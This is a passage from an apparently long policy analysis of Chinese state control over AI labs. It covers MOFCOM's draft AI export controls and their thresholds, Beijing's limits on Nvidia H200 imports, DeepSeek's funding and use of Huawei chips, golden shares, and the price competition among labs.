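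The October draft contains no such ban on publishing large models. Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV-affiliated account that announced the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations, explained that work on the draft had begun in the first half of the year and that officials had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng compared the October draft with a version from a few months earlier and said that it met several of the companies' concerns.

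This account comes from state media, which have an interest in making the process look friendly, but the draft's long list of exemptions and the CAC's retreat over its 2023 rules both support it. Labs seem to have had a good deal of influence over a measure meant to restrict them.

### Announcement 48 and its three tests

In Announcement 48, issued on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Of the proposed additions, 23 are AI technologies, 12 concern solar panels and five concern biomedicine.

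China has revised its catalogue of controlled technology exports many times since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's owner sold its American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The addition gave Beijing a say over any sale.

Six of the catalogue's AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions that require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibited technologies include AI systems that write malicious code, disguise it from defenders and could attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. MOFCOM said that such controls would help to keep AI "under human control", according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.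 Some firms have reduced the cyber abilities of models they release, but the catalogue does not restrict what a lab builds and uses in China.

The entry that matters most to the leading labs covers the core technology of large models, which includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and methods for speeding up training. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, makes clear that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

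- The lab used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", an official category of information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note an exception for models whose training material contains no more than 0.1% such data, if the lab also meets other conditions.

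The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from American rules. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used it, as does California's frontier AI law, SB 53, to help determine which developers must tell the government about their safety work. MOFCOM's draft instead uses it to determine what needs a licence to leave China. A Chinese lab that passed 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations to MOFCOM under the draft if it kept the model in China.

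No Chinese lab had released a model of that kind by 20 October, as far as ChinaTalk could tell. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. For now, only the other two tests have any practical effect.

### Three models under the tests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 meets the size test, with more than 2 trillion parameters, but its training used well under 10²⁶ operations. Large Chinese models often have this profile because their makers are short of chips and use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any given piece of text. Alibaba has published Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by the usual naming convention has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time.

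A common rule of thumb shows how much this matters. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A lab training a model with 95 billion active parameters would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, it would need about 7 trillion. A test based on computing power alone would therefore miss most of the big Chinese models, which is presumably why MOFCOM added a size test.

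The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and Moonshot has published K3's weights, so a bank in Nairobi can keep running K3. But Moonshot would need a licence to send the bank its unpublished training code.

DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters or 10²⁶ operations when ChinaTalk checked. Its models could still fall under the ranking test, which is loosely drafted. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms without naming any, and a lab could rank in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide calls to its model, safety or training efficiency. A cheap and popular model could qualify on usage even if a dozen others were stronger.

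DeepSeek seems to have taken this possibility seriously. It had completed a registration by 22 October, although firms have to register only technology on MOFCOM's list and must judge for themselves whether theirs is on it. None of its published models met the tests for size or computing power, so DeepSeek may have registered because of the rankings. It may also have been preparing a larger model, or just being careful with a ministry that could do it serious harm.

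Suppose Alibaba built a model with 8 billion parameters to answer customers' emails and licensed it to a retailer in Jakarta. The model would be far below both numerical thresholds and probably outside any top ten, so Alibaba could export it freely. This is not certain, because a small model might rank very high for training efficiency.

The ranking test also applies on the day of export, so the status of an unchanged model can shift over time. A lab could sign a contract when its model ranked twelfth in a usage table, then find that it ranked ninth when the weights were due. Once enough newer models overtook it, the test would no longer restrict its export.

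### Ways of reaching foreign customers

Whether a lab needs permission also depends on how its customers use the model. MOFCOM looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to its written answers to reporters. A customer who sends questions to a server in China receives answers but not the technology. The table shows how the draft would treat a model that meets one of the three tests.

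| How the model reaches people abroad | An export under the draft? | What the lab would need |
|---|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website, from servers in China | No | Nothing |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or laptop | No | Nothing |
| On servers abroad that the lab itself runs | Yes | Probably an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Yes | An ordinary licence |
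| As a new release of open weights | Yes | An automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | No | Nothing |

MOFCOM says that under an automatic licence, a lab could export almost as soon as it filed the form. Oddly, this would make it easier for DeepSeek to publish the weights of a powerful new model than to sell them to one bank in Nairobi, because the sale would need an ordinary licence. Once it had published the weights, DeepSeek would not need a licence to let the bank, or an American cloud company, run the model.

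The arrangement makes more sense if MOFCOM wants foreign developers to depend on Chinese models while it protects the technical secrets behind them. If its main worry were the spread of dangerous models, it would have controlled open releases more tightly than transfers to a single customer, because a lab can at least ask a single customer to return or delete a model. MOFCOM says it aims to encourage open source as well as protect security. Judging by the table, it seems to favour openness when the two conflict, except for the prohibited technologies, for which Akin lists no automatic licences.

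### What is in force

The tests and licences are still proposals, but since 16 October any company that exports a technology on the draft list has had to register with MOFCOM first, even if the export had already begun. This applies when it sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and MOFCOM can add other situations. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary duty like this.

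In its registration, the company states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and for roughly how much money. Registration is not a licence, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress, so its purpose for now is to show officials what technology is leaving China. In ChinaTalk's view, MOFCOM wants better data before it decides what to license.

Filing with MOFCOM may matter for restraint more than the ministry intended, because it fills part of the gap that the CAC's registrations leave. MiniMax said that its filing covered some recent models and some forthcoming ones, according to a Reuters report cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry therefore now learns of at least a few models before their release, but only those that a lab wants to send abroad. The announcement does not mention safety tests among the main things a company must report.

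The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 20 November Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes them as a proposal, though its wording suggests it was written before the comment period ended. MOFCOM does not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December.

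### What the controls cost the labs

The draft would cover more models every year, because the size threshold is fixed and the models are growing. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass 2 trillion. MOFCOM has promised to take outdated technology off the list, but it has not said how often.

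Labs that sell access through an API are largely unaffected. The burden falls on labs that license closed models to foreign companies, which often want to run a model on their own machines to protect their data. Those labs will need permission from Chinese officials, while American competitors such as OpenAI will not. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to consult lawyers when designing a product, because the way customers access a model now determines which rules apply.

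Investors seem to have expected worse. On 23 October, after news of the two registrations, MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17% and Z.ai's by more than 8%, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權*. Both stocks had been falling for months, so investors may have been more relieved than enthusiastic.

Some smaller companies may even gain. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes the founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad, who said that firms like his had previously held back because they had to guess where the limits were. It also quotes a stock analyst who thinks that registration will reassure foreign customers. Chinese founders seldom criticise a new policy in the Chinese press, so the share prices are better evidence.

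### A veto at the border

The travel list, the Manus order and Announcement 48 show that the state can stop almost anything from leaving China and is willing to annoy important people to do it. They do not show officials telling any lab what to train or when to finish. The draft would let a lab train a model of any size, use it however it liked at home and sell access to it worldwide, which a government that wanted its labs to slow down would be unlikely to allow.

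The strongest reply is that the state doesn't need to direct the labs' work if it controls who can leave and who can buy them. Engineers who cannot easily leave, at companies that foreigners cannot buy, will strengthen China whatever they choose to work on. Officials may well see it this way. But the state would then be benefiting from choices the labs still make themselves, and each lab still has to worry about what its Chinese rivals will release next.

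The controls could unintentionally affect the pace of development. ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to publish very large models before the final catalogue takes effect, since weights that are already public will be exempt. A lab rushing to publish is likely to spend less time on safety tests. The promise of automatic licences for open releases weakens this incentive, because a lab that trusts the promise loses little by waiting. Labs could also keep new models just under 2 trillion parameters, which would change the models' design but not necessarily make them less capable.

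Officials could use the same controls to restrain AI development. MOFCOM could refuse automatic licences for open releases of dangerous models, since nobody can reverse such a release. It could also apply its existing export threshold of 10²⁶ operations to training, and require labs to register before starting a run of that size. No Chinese lab seems to have reached that threshold, so the requirement would place almost no burden on labs today.

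## What the state decides about chips, money and priorities

Officials could steer a lab by controlling its chips and the money it spends, without telling it what to train. The state and the labs have differed most clearly over buying advanced chips. Chinese technology companies ordered more than two million of one American processor, but Beijing has let only a small number into the country.

### The Nvidia chips that Beijing held back

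Labs use AI chips to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. For training, Chinese labs most want chips from the American company Nvidia, but US export controls have barred its strongest products from China since 2022. Nvidia offered Chinese customers a weaker chip, the H20, which the Trump administration banned and then allowed again in 2025.

Chinese officials then publicly raised their own objection. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but did not tell Chinese companies to stop buying the H20.

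Accounts of what officials told the companies come only from anonymous sources. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Reuters later reported that Beijing had in effect blocked H20 sales from about August.

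In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chip is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and Chinese companies ordered nearly three times as many as Nvidia had in stock, at about $27,000 each. Reuters reported in *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*, published by The Business Times, that on 13 January 2026 officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary, and customs officers told import agents that the H200 could not enter China. One source called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now".

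The officials gave no reasons and did not define "necessary". They had also considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a set share of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

In April Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, blamed the Chinese government for the lack of sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Devdiscourse's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

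Kessler's testimony shows that few chips had arrived, but not why. He had a reason to stress the low number, because his critics in Congress thought Washington was licensing too many. American conditions also slowed sales. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists a cap on volumes, testing in the United States and a 25% tariff. But by May Washington had cleared 272,000 older AI chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, as Eastland and Ford found in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. That makes Beijing's reluctance the likelier explanation.

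Beijing eased its position in July, when labs were short of computing power. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000. China's embassy in Washington said only that the country's position on US chip exports had been consistent. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without giving up its goal of self-sufficiency.

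The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two people told Reuters in a report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

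The Hong Kong figure is hard to check. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October from the chip family that includes the H200. At $27,000 a chip, that would be about 90,000 chips, so most of the stockpile may have been unsold. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

Many of these reports come from Reuters or The Information, so they are not all independent. But they are consistent with Nvidia's statement in May that it had earned nothing from the H200 in China, and with the remarks by American officials. Beijing overruled the labs on chips they badly wanted. American controls created the chip shortage, but Beijing has chosen to prolong part of it, apparently to give Chinese chipmakers a market and to avoid depending on the United States.

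Small quantities of H200s have arrived through intermediaries despite the control. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

A rough calculation shows how much this power could affect frontier models. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ training operations a second at peak, and a large training run might achieve a third of that rate. A lab using 10,000 H200s would then need about ten weeks to match the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for the largest Chinese training runs, and nearly a year to reach 10²⁶. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁶ in about five weeks.

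Approval of chip imports is now Beijing's closest equivalent to a limit on AI development, though officials seem to use it for industrial policy. It does not cover Chinese-made chips or computing that labs rent abroad. Washington moved to restrict those rentals in November.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

The state can stop a lab from buying a chip more easily than it can make the lab succeed with a different one. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, authorities urged it to use Ascend chips made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but by August DeepSeek had still not completed a successful training run for its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's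 for inference.

The difficulties also delayed R2, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025). The article also relies on anonymous sources, probably the same ones, so it adds little confirmation.

If the reports are right, official advice delayed DeepSeek by months while its rivals kept releasing models. This is one of the few known cases in which officials influenced how a Chinese lab trained a model. But DeepSeek could return to Nvidia when Huawei's chips failed, and nobody has reported that officials punished it. Full state direction would have meant an order to finish the run on Huawei's Ascend chips however long it took, but the authorities seem only to have pressed DeepSeek to try them.

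DeepSeek has since moved towards Huawei by choice, or at least with reasons of its own. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026). In October Mint reported that DeepSeek still used Nvidia for its most complex training but was working with Huawei to shift more of that work to Chinese chips. A company that might lose its supply of American chips at any time would want an alternative even without official prompting. Beijing's own import limits add to that risk, so they push labs towards Huawei more steadily than any single conversation with officials could.

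### Who pays for the labs

Officials have much less control over the labs' money. DeepSeek long refused outside capital, but it changed course in 2026 to pay for computing power and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

State investors supplied about 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% of its second, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which relays The Information. Besides the two telephone carriers, they included the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities. The table combines these shares with the amounts reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The figures for state investors in the second round and for other investors are estimated from the totals.

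| Source of DeepSeek's money | First round, June 2026 (billion yuan) | Second round, October 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, the founder | About 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | About 10 | 10 |
| CATL, the battery maker, and its affiliates | About 5 | 10 |
| State investors | About 1 | About 28 |
| Others | About 15 | About 57 |
| Total | About 51 | 105.5 |

The second group of investors holds 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership, and the state's share of that stake comes to a little under 5% of the company. None of these investors, including the state-owned ones, has votes, even though their financial share of the partnership grew when Liang's consulting company cut its interest from 83.33% to 0.0001%. The state AI fund is still the only outside investor with votes.

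The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its target while raising its second round because high-end Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and it wanted a cushion in case an AI bubble burst. Beijing's import limits probably helped raise those prices, along with American controls, so state investors were helping DeepSeek cover a cost that state policy had increased. A single plan is therefore unlikely to explain both the import limits and the investment.

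Before the first funding round, Liang told investors that basic research came ahead of short-term profit and that DeepSeek would keep releasing open models, which is not what a government eager for quick returns would want to hear. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang repeatedly stressed his aim of building AGI. Those who invested accepted a five-year ban on selling their stakes.

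Other leading labs can get money from their parent companies or, like Z.ai and MiniMax, from the stock market. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds, though much of Alibaba's spending will serve cloud customers. City governments offer subsidies, as Cheng and Lim found, but a lab with other funding can turn down grants with unwelcome conditions.

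A stock listing gives officials leverage over a company. Mint reported that DeepSeek wants to list in Shanghai early in 2027 and has hired Citic Securities to advise it. The exchange and the national securities regulator must both approve the listing, so officials could stop it as they stopped Ant Group's. Liang would have good reason to avoid offending them while the application is pending. The evidence so far, though, suggests that DeepSeek decides how to spend its money and that state investors are paying for a stake.

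### Golden shares and Party committees

State bodies have used golden shares, small stakes with special rights, since the middle of the last decade, first to reform state-owned companies and then in media and technology. Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data, says a small stake lets a media company grow with private and foreign capital while the government keeps some influence. *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that in 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content.

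The large AI developers ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all have golden shares somewhere in their groups. Angela Huyue Zhang said that the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina had let the government appoint a director, veto important corporate decisions and have a more direct say over content, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. Such a veto could in principle cover a large purchase of chips or a plan to build a data centre.

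At Alibaba, the rights seem to be in a part of the company separate from the AI lab. On 4 January 2023, a fund set up by the CAC bought 1% of a subsidiary called Guangzhou Lujiao. People familiar with the deal said the aim was tighter control of content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser. The subsidiary appointed a new director named Zhou Mo, which is also the name of a mid-level CAC official. Alibaba's cloud business makes the Qwen models, so a director at Guangzhou Lujiao has no formal vote on what the Qwen team trains.

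ByteDance is harder to judge, because the state's stake is in one of its main Chinese operating companies and outsiders do not know how far the veto reaches. There seems to be no public evidence that a golden share has changed a decision about training or releasing a model at any of the three companies. The reports on DeepSeek also do not describe any special rights for the state AI fund beyond its votes.

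Party committees are more common and even less visible. The Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work, and China's company law requires companies to provide the conditions a branch needs for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee leads and discusses major decisions before managers make them. The Party constitution gives the Party organisation in a private company a weaker role, which includes guiding the firm to obey the law and carrying out Party policy among the staff.

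Formally, a Party secretary at a private lab cannot choose its next model. But the secretary may also be a senior manager, and can carry unwritten messages to and from officials. No committee is known to have overruled a private lab's researchers, though such meetings are private. The chip reports show that instructions can leak when they cost companies a lot of money, which is some reason to think an expensive order about training would leak too.

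### What the plans ask for

China's published AI plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued "opinions" on the AI+ Initiative, its program for spreading AI through the economy. The opinions call for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. They list six areas for AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

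They also encourage new model architectures and more efficient training, but they set no target for model capabilities and assign no lab a project or a computing budget. Ministries and local governments have to carry out the initiative, so a lab that missed all of the initiative's targets would not be disobeying an order.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, has a similar emphasis. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several core technologies, including integrated circuits. It also called for full implementation of AI+ and told the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial uses.

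This difference helps to explain the treatment of the H200. A planner who reads the recommendations will conclude that China must learn to make its own chips, whatever the short-term drawbacks, and learn to use AI models. Keeping American chips out serves the first aim and hurts the second only a little if Chinese processors can handle inference, since hospitals and factories need to run models but few need to train new ones. This reading fits The Information's account of the July decision, in which officials wanted firms to prioritize Chinese chips for inference and buy H200s for training.

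The leading labs have put more of their effort into building more capable models, which the plans barely mention. Liang told investors in September that DeepSeek's revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to Mint, and the next month the company finished raising about $15 billion. A business that mainly wanted to spread its existing models through Chinese industry would have much less need for that much capital or for Nvidia's best training chips. The fundraising is only a rough guide to priorities, because labs rarely publish how they divide their computing between training and serving customers, and DeepSeek will spend some of the money on both.

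The plans may leave frontier training to the labs because officials already trust the labs to pursue it. That would explain why state investors were happy to fund a founder who talks about AGI. But even then, the state would be approving a goal the labs had chosen rather than directing the race.

This could change through the H200 applications. Companies have to tell officials why they want the chips, so an official could approve a request to train a model for hospitals and refuse one for a larger general-purpose model. Officials could also give one favoured lab most of the supply. The known allocations, about 10,000 chips each for several big companies, look more like rationing than an attempt to favour one company.

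## How hard Chinese labs compete with one another

If Chinese labs race each other whether or not officials approve, a government that wanted to slow them would have to overcome their rivalry as well as write a rule. Showing that the labs are racing is easier than showing that officials do not control the race. The best tests are again cases where the state and the labs wanted different things. In 2026 officials objected to price wars, and apparently to labs sending customers' data to the United States.

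### What the filings record

The broadest evidence of domestic rivalry comes from the CAC's public registers. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 records filed up to November 2025 and concluded that Chinese AI was "a free-for-all, not a central plan". She sorted the records of generative-AI services into development and deployment. A software firm that retrains an open model on medical texts counts as a developer, while a bank that puts DeepSeek's model on its help page unchanged counts as a deployer. To see what the leading developers were making, she used a second set of records, which covers algorithms that generate text, images, video or sound, and left out recommendation and ranking algorithms.

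Private companies have filed most of the entries for both development and deployment since 2023. State bodies became more active, but even the busiest filed few models. Inspur, an IT group, filed seven, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Universities and public institutes more often built models for a narrow field than for general use. Tongji University's civil engineers, for example, built CivilGPT. State-owned companies also rely on private ones. According to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, they typically work with an established technology firm, as the electricity company State Grid does with Alibaba. Some of the 22% of tools that Trivium traced to state-linked owners are therefore probably private technology under a state-owned company's name.

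Qian also found that most leading developers specialise. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on general-purpose text models, while Alibaba's filings lean towards shopping and Tencent's towards entertainment. The four biggest technology companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent) all offer virtual humans, computer-generated presenters that can host livestreams. The start-up 01.AI has moved from consumer products to helping businesses use AI, mainly with DeepSeek's models. Qian takes this variety as a sign that companies are aiming more for products they can sell than for the most capable model.

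The records are weak evidence for that conclusion. They list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, which counts as much as CivilGPT's. Qian acknowledges that new versions don't appear in the registers and that development is far more active than the filings suggest. The registers also leave out military research, tools that companies use only internally, and services offered only abroad. They contain nothing about money, chips, staff or unreleased models. A company could put nearly all its computing power into one general-purpose model, register a dozen small shopping tools, and appear from the registers to have little interest in the frontier.

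The dates of the filings are better evidence of rivalry. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Deployments jumped about three months later, and new models about six months later. Officials usually take two to three months to approve a deployment and two to five months for a new model, so companies must have rushed to put R1 into their products within weeks, while competing developers hurried to finish their own models. Even this evidence calls for some caution, because Qian thinks the state may have coordinated an earlier wave of new developers in mid-2023.

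Labs also react to each other much faster than the registers can record. Within about a week of Moonshot releasing Kimi K2 in July 2025, Alibaba updated Qwen to score higher on the coding tasks that had made K2 popular, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China's AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*.

### Price cuts and free tea

雷 (2026), in *Token价格分化，豆包加速商业化*, distinguishes two rounds of price cuts. In the first half of 2024, the models were much alike, and companies attracted developers with low prices and free allowances, funded with their own money. In the second round, which began in 2026, some companies still relied on subsidies, but the main companies had made their models cheaper to run. Xiaomi, for example, stores the results of processing text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions, and can reuse them for about 93% of such text, so each request takes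 much less work.

Companies that charge low prices in the second round are therefore not necessarily losing money, but they still put pressure on competitors whose costs have not fallen. A UBS analyst told 雷 that a company chasing volume through low prices would reduce its profits and might make its service less reliable. Semafor's *China's AI giants target enterprise profits* described the same threat to margins in August 2026, when Alibaba and Tencent were bundling their models into workplace tools to find paying customers.

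Two months later the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, reported that prices had recovered. Its adjusted average price for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *价格战结束，2026年国内大模型服务均价涨至13.46元，仍远低于国外* (2026). The foreign models it monitored averaged about 117.8 yuan. 聯合新聞網 reported that the institute attributed the increase to a chip shortage and to business customers moving to flagship models, which need several times as much computing power.

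Customers may have moved to more expensive models, which would raise the institute's average even if the price of each model fell. Chinese labs announced large price cuts in May and June. A worldwide index of spending on tokens also fell from $2.05 in late May to $0.97 on 31 August, and an investment manager quoted by 聯合新聞網 attributed the fall to cheap Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The institute's average is therefore good evidence that customers were paying more, but weak evidence that the labs had stopped undercutting each other.

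The big companies also spent heavily on winning users. In February 2026 Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan (about $431 million) in giveaways to attract people to its Qwen app over the Chinese New Year holiday. Tencent had promised 1 billion yuan for its Yuanbao chatbot and Baidu 500 million for its own, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba to spend three billion yuan for Chinese New Year AI push*. They were copying Tencent's 2015 campaign, which used digital versions of the red envelopes of cash that people give at New Year to sign users up to its payment service. The service then gained ground on the dominant Alipay.

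Alibaba's offers included bubble tea at 0.01 yuan a cup. The company said it received more than 10 million orders in nine hours, and it had to suspend the coupons temporarily because its systems could not cope, according to Inside Retail's *Billions in red envelopes*. ByteDance got publicity when the state broadcaster chose its cloud business as the only AI partner for the holiday gala, the most-watched television programme of the year. The companies evidently thought that whichever chatbot people used habitually could also handle their shopping, travel and payments.

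### The campaign against involution

Officials also dislike involution because companies that sell below cost to gain market share push the cost onto their suppliers and hold wages down, according to Newsit's *Η Κίνα καλεί την Alibaba και άλλες πλατφόρμες* (2026).

The campaign against involution had reached online shopping, food delivery and electric cars by June 2026, according to The Standard's *China's Pinduoduo, JD.com among 5 summoned over false advertising*. Its legal tools were mostly designed for shopping. A law revised in June 2025 forbids platforms to force merchants to sell below cost, and guidelines from early 2026 warn platforms about selling below cost themselves. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, quoted a hotel owner whose booking platform had been cutting his room prices without telling him. Under pressure from regulators, the platform dropped the feature that made these cuts.

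On 13 February 2026, two days before the New Year holiday began, the national market regulator summoned seven companies: Alibaba, its delivery service Taobao Flash Sale, ByteDance's video app Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the food-delivery company Meituan. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent own four of China's main AI developers, and three of these four owners had just promised a combined 4.5 billion yuan in chatbot giveaways, so the Russian site vc.ru described the meeting as an order to AI companies.

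The regulator's statement does not support that description. According to the law firm Kangxin's summary, *国家市場監督管理総局、主要プラットフォーム企業7社を行政指導*, officials told the companies to obey the laws on pricing, advertising and unfair competition and to stop excessive price cuts. They did not mention chatbots or the price of AI models, though they may have raised the giveaways in private. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which sell little besides AI, were not there.

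This makes it possible to compare companies that officials had summoned with those they had not. The table lists what several had done to their prices by mid-June. It draws on 雷 and on Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*.

| Company | Summoned in February? | Price changes by mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | 50% off Qwen3.7-Max during a shopping festival |
| Tencent | Yes | Nearly 70% off its Hy-MT2-Pro model |
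| ByteDance | Yes, through Douyin | A smaller video model at half the price of the standard one |
| DeepSeek | No | 75% off V4-Pro, permanently |
| Xiaomi | No | Up to 99% off MiMo-V2.5 |
| MiniMax | No | Half off its new M3 models |
| Moonshot | No | A small increase for K2.6 |

The summoned companies cut prices much as the others did. Officials probably never asked them at the February meeting to stop cutting prices on AI models, so the companies probably weren't defying them. If the meeting was meant to stop the cuts, it failed. The comparison is good evidence that the state was not managing AI prices in the first half of 2026, but poor evidence that it couldn't have.

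On 11 June, Beijing's city regulator summoned Taobao, JD.com, Douyin and two other shopping platforms before the "618" sales festival. According to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026), officials complained that Taobao had advertised "10 billion yuan" of subsidies without confirming that it had spent the money. Taobao's owner, Alibaba, was offering its AI model at half price as part of the same festival, but the reported complaints were all about shopping.

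In September Shu Wei, a vice minister at the national market regulator, said that officials would investigate the costs of companies that engaged in "malicious" low-price competition between 2026 and 2030, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). If officials applied this to AI, they could ask DeepSeek to prove that its prices covered its costs. Their warnings do not seem to have changed AI companies' plans much so far. 观点新媒体's *阿里、字节、腾讯明年上半年AI办公广告预算合计超10亿元* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance each plan to spend about 400 million yuan advertising their AI office tools in the first half of 2027, and that Tencent's budget brings the total above 1 billion.

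Even a successful campaign might not slow AI development. Shu said he wanted to steer companies towards quality and efficiency. For a lab, better quality mostly means a more capable model, so a rule against cheap models could push the labs to compete harder on capability, which is what worries people who want to slow AI.

### Cities that pay for models

Local governments encourage the rivalry. In Qian's data, the same five places that dominated Trivium's count account for over 80% of development and deployment, and the top three for over 60%. The five already had most of the talent and money, and their cities and districts also pay companies to build and register models. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities in the five places offer 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each filing, and some local governments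 hand out vouchers for renting computing power.

These sums can matter to a small company. A single reward at Xuhui's highest rate would have covered the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model. Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model (a general model that others can build on) trained on at least 10 billion tokens. The largest models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a far smaller model could qualify. But 50 million yuan is less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek raised in October, so the rewards probably have little influence on how the leading labs work.

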